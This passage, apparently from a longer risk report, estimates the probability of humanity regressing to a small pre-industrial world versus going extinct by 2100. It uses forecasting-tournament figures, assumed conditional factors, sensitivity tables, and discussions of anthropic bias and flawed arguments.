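Forecasters have published estimates of the first probability in the chain. For most of the others, the evidence supports only a wide range, so calculating the overall probability requires assuming some values. Doing so at least shows which assumptions the answer depends on.

### Catastrophes without AI

The values below are for catastrophes before 2100 that AI does not cause.

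| Factor | Value | Published or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 7% | Published: superforecasters' 9.05% for any cause, minus 2.13% for AI |
| Worldwide loss of industry | 10% | Assumed |
| Population below one billion for a century | 100% | Assumed, to keep the example simple |
| Some people survive | 99% | Assumed |
| No recovery within a century | 50% | Assumed |
| Lasting disorder | 50% | Assumed |

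The chance of a small pre-industrial world that lasts a century, with or without lasting disorder, is 0.07 × 0.10 × 0.99 × 0.50 = 0.35%, or about 1 in 290. Regression also requires lasting disorder, which halves the chance to 0.17%. Both figures assume a 50% chance of recovery, although survivors without lasting states would probably take longer to rebuild.

The same forecasts give two very different figures for extinction from causes other than AI. The superforecasters' medians for nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, natural pathogens and non-human causes add up to 0.09%, but subtracting their 0.38% for AI from their 1% for any cause gives 0.62%. Regression is almost twice as likely as extinction if the first figure is right, but less than a third as likely if the second is.

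The gap is possible because medians, unlike averages, need not add up to the median for the total. Suppose one forecaster gives nuclear war a 1% chance of causing extinction, another gives engineered disease 1%, a third gives asteroids 1%, and each gives zero to the other two causes. The median for each cause is zero, so the medians add up to zero, but all three forecasters put the total at 1%. Hadshar notes that the tournament asked about total risk as a separate question. The catastrophe forecasts have the same problem on a much smaller scale, with four medians that add up to 5.9%, compared with 6.9% by subtraction.

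The chain gives a rough check on the two extinction figures. With these values, the chance of a worldwide loss of industry is 0.7%. If every non-AI extinction happened through such a loss, a total non-AI extinction risk of 0.62% would mean that 89% of these losses killed everyone, which is very hard to reconcile with the evidence about farmers, fishing communities and islands. A total of 0.09% would mean that 13% of them did, still well above the 1% assumed here. Some of the difference could come from disasters that kill everyone directly, or from dangers missing from the tournament's list. Even so, the lower figure fits the evidence on survival much better.

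The experts' forecasts instead make extinction much more likely than regression. Subtracting the AI experts' 12% from all experts' 20% leaves an 8% chance of other catastrophes, and the same assumptions then give a 0.20% chance of regression. The chance of extinction from these other causes is about 1.5% if we add up the specialists' own figures for nuclear war, disease and non-human causes, or 3% by subtraction. The two groups have been about equally accurate so far, so we can't use their records to choose between their forecasts.

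### Catastrophes caused by AI

For AI, the risk of extinction is a large part of the risk of catastrophe, so it makes sense to subtract it first and apply the other factors to what remains.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI (published) | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI (published) | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe with survivors | 1.75% | 9% |
| Industry also fails worldwide (20%, assumed) | 0.35% | 1.8% |
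| No recovery within a century (50%, assumed) | 0.18% | 0.9% |
| Lasting disorder as well (50%, assumed) | 0.09% | 0.45% |

The superforecasters' figures imply that extinction is about twice as likely as a small pre-industrial world and about four times as likely as regression. The experts' figures imply that it is about three times as likely as a small pre-industrial world and about seven times as likely as regression.

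This result depends largely on the assumed factors. Nobody has measured how often an AI catastrophe with survivors would end industry. The 20% is a guess that allows for wars and sabotage, which might end industry, and for successful takeovers, which would probably keep it running. For a small pre-industrial world to be as likely as extinction, the figure would have to be 43% using the superforecasters' estimates, or 67% using the experts'. Once lasting disorder is included, extinction is more likely on the experts' estimates even if every AI catastrophe with survivors ended industry, because a quarter of the 9% chance of such a catastrophe is less than the 3% chance of extinction.

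The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gives newer estimates for catastrophe but none for extinction. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%. If a quarter of those catastrophes killed everyone, as the 2022 AI experts' medians imply, the chance of extinction would be 2.5% and the chance of regression about 0.38%. With slow progress and a 2% chance of catastrophe, both figures would be a fifth as large, so their ratio would stay the same.

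Some panel members doubted that anyone can separate AI from other causes. They argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others regarded the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. If the first group is right, the two calculations overlap, because a nuclear war that began with an AI error could appear in both.

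If the risks from different causes don't overlap, we can add the superforecasters' figures to get a 0.26% chance of regression from any cause by 2100, or about 1 in 380. The chance of extinction is 0.47% if we add the separate medians and 1% if we use their direct answer. Extinction is therefore more likely than regression, even on the lower figure, and AI accounts for most of the extinction risk. If we drop the requirement for disorder, the chance of a small, pre-industrial world is 0.52%, which is between the two extinction estimates.

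### Changing one assumption at a time

We can see which assumptions matter most by varying each factor in the non-AI calculation while keeping the rest fixed. The starting result is 0.17%.

| Factor | Range tried | Chance of regression |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 5% to 8% | 0.12% to 0.20% |
| Worldwide loss of industry | 2% to 50% | 0.03% to 0.87% |
| Population below one billion for a century | 25% to 100% | 0.04% to 0.17% |
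| Some people survive | 90% to 99.9% | 0.16% to 0.17% |
| Lasting disorder | 20% to 90% | 0.07% to 0.31% |
| No recovery within a century | 37% to 97% | 0.13% to 0.34% |

The range for catastrophe runs from the 2026 panel's figure to the 2022 experts' figure. The range for recovery comes from Luisa Rodriguez's most optimistic waiting time and the longest one in her main version. The other ranges are judgements.

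The chance of losing industry after a catastrophe affects the result far more than any other input. If that chance is below about 5%, regression is less likely than non-AI extinction, even using the lower extinction estimate. If it is above about 36%, regression is more likely, even using the higher estimate. Between those values, the ranking depends on which extinction estimate one accepts.

The chance of survival hardly affects the chance of regression, because it is close to 100% throughout the range. It affects the chance of extinction much more. If it falls from 99% to 90%, the chance that industry is lost worldwide and everyone then dies rises from 0.007% to 0.07%.

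Using the lowest value in every row gives a 0.002% chance of regression, while using the highest gives 3.5%. The assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but some of them are probably linked. For example, if power stations are hard to restart, governments may also be hard to restore.

### What would make regression the default

With the starting values, a non-AI catastrophe has about a 2.5% chance of leading to regression. For regression to be more likely than not after a catastrophe, the loss of industry, lasting disorder and a century without recovery would each need a probability of about 80%. If the population limit were just as uncertain, each of the four conditions would need a probability of about 84%.

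Regression could be the single most likely result if the values were somewhat lower. Suppose industry has an 80% chance of failing worldwide, and lasting disorder and a failure to recover each have a 70% chance.

| Result of the catastrophe | Chance |
|---|---|
| Regression | 39% |
| Industry fails, but lasting states survive or return | 24% |
| Industry survives in some region | 20% |
| Industry fails and disorder lasts, but industry returns within a century | 17% |
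| Extinction | 1% |

Values this high are implausible for most catastrophes but easier to defend for a full-scale nuclear war. So someone could reasonably argue that regression is the default after such a war without believing the same of catastrophes in general.

Regression cannot be the most likely future this century on either group's forecasts, whatever we assume about the later factors. Even if every catastrophe led to regression, the chance of regression by 2100 would be only 9% according to the superforecasters and 20% according to the experts. For that chance to exceed 50%, catastrophe itself would have to be much more likely. For example, if three catastrophes in four led to regression, the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 would have to be at least 67%, or nearly 1.5% a year, which is about twelve times the rate the superforecasters' figures imply.

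The risk of regression adds up over a longer period, but slowly. If the non-AI risk stayed at 0.17% for every 78 years, the span the tournament covered, regression would take some 30,000 years to become more likely than not. Anyone who thinks regression is the default for the next few centuries has to expect either far more catastrophes or far worse ones.

### Linked events and mixed definitions

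Under the starting assumptions, ignoring the conditions in the chain produces a very large error. The overall chance this century is 0.7% for losing industry worldwide, 0.35% for survivors then also facing lasting disorder, and 0.17% for their also failing to recover. Multiplying these three figures by the 7% chance of a catastrophe gives about three in a billion. That is nearly 600,000 times lower than the correct figure of 0.17%, because the calculation counts the 7% chance of a catastrophe four times.

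A subtler version of the mistake is possible even when every factor looks conditional. Suppose we can't tell whether modern civilisation is robust or fragile, and think each equally likely. In a robust world, a catastrophe has a 1% chance of ending industry, and disorder and a failure to recover each have a 20% chance. In a fragile world, the figures are 19%, 80% and 80%. The averages are 10%, 50% and 50%, as in the starting example. But if industry does fail, the world is almost certainly fragile, so the probability of disorder rises from 50% to 77%. Calculating the risk in each world separately and then averaging gives a 0.42% chance of regression, more than twice the original result. One can catch this mistake by asking, at each step, whether the earlier events would change one's estimate of the next.

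Mixed definitions can be just as misleading. Hadshar sets the superforecasters' 1% for extinction beside the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a century. Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes a regression from which people never recover. Comparing his figure with a separate estimate for regression would therefore count permanent regression on both sides.

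Death tolls can mislead in the same way. Hadshar also quotes Metaculus forecasts of a 3.99% chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 and a 1.9% chance that it kills more than 95%. A 95% loss today would leave 400 million people, who might be living in the kind of world that regression describes. Readers who mistake the 1.9% for a forecast of extinction would therefore conclude that about half of AI catastrophes kill everyone.

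### Whether survival so far is evidence of safety

Humanity has survived every danger it has faced, but if it had died out, nobody would be here to observe that. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record therefore understates the risk.

Their main example is easiest to follow with a hundred planets like Earth. Over a million years, each has a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption, and its people have a 10% chance of surviving one. About fifty planets have an eruption, and people survive on five of those. That leaves 55 inhabited planets, and only five of them, or 9%, have had an eruption. Inhabitants who took 9% as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as the chance of surviving an eruption falls.

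Ćirković and colleagues expect this bias to affect hazards whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth, such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars. Evidence from beyond Earth can reduce the bias. For instance, astronomers can count the asteroids that cross Earth's orbit, and that count doesn't depend on our having survived past impacts.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes this idea. He agrees that past eruptions will be unusually rare on planets where life has survived. But long survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and he argues that the two effects cancel out. Suppose geologists find one eruption in eleven million years, which life had a 10% chance of surviving. If the chance of an eruption is one in eleven per million years, the probability of that record is about 3.9%. If the chance is one in two, it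 is about 0.05%. The record therefore favours the lower rate by 72 to 1. The 10% chance of survival reduces both probabilities by the same factor, so it doesn't affect this ratio.

Thomas adds that a Martian who had watched Earth from a safe distance would have the same record and should draw the same conclusion. It would be odd if we had to reason differently only because our lives had been at stake. His argument seems right for a long record, though it relies on a disputed view of how people should reason about which of many possible observers they are. He also applies it to our own species, arguing that our survival for 200,000 years is strong evidence against a natural extinction risk as high as one in 14,000 a year.

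The dispute has little effect on estimates of regression, because nearly all the disasters that could cause it leave survivors. The superforecasters' medians imply that people would survive about 98% of nuclear catastrophes. If we use that figure instead of 10%, the formula used by Ćirković and colleagues gives an underestimate of only 1%. The underestimate is still only about 2% if we also leave out regressed worlds, where nobody would be compiling statistics. The short record is a much bigger problem for estimates of nuclear war.

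### When the argument is less reliable than its answer

A very small probability may say more about the model that produced it than about the world. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk assessment gives the chance of disaster only if its argument is sound. The full chance is:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Here *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report estimates the risk at one in a billion but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If the risk would be one in a thousand given such a flaw, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate.

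Flaws of this kind are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also discuss a physics paper that put the chance of a particle collider turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about thirty steps. If each step had even a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk.

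An estimate that is already close to zero can be too low by far more than it can be too high, though better understanding might still show that a danger is smaller than it looked. A flaw in the argument for a 50% chance could make that estimate either too high or too low, so underestimation is a much more serious problem for extinction than for the middle factors in the chain.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the reasoning behind the non-AI estimates is badly wrong, and that the true chance of each outcome would then be 2%. The estimate for extinction rises from 0.09% to 0.19%, and the estimate for regression rises from 0.17% to 0.26%. Regression is still more likely than extinction, but by about 40% instead of almost 100%. Careful forecasters may already have allowed for such mistakes, in which case this adjustment would count them twice, but an estimate made by multiplying assumed factors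 does not include such an allowance.

Several independent arguments for a conclusion are safer than a single long one, because a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. Ord and colleagues also recommend asking other people to repeat the calculation, setting up a team to argue that the danger is real, and testing the model on smaller, more frequent disasters. For example, a model of how industry would fail worldwide should reproduce the time it took to restore power after large regional blackouts.
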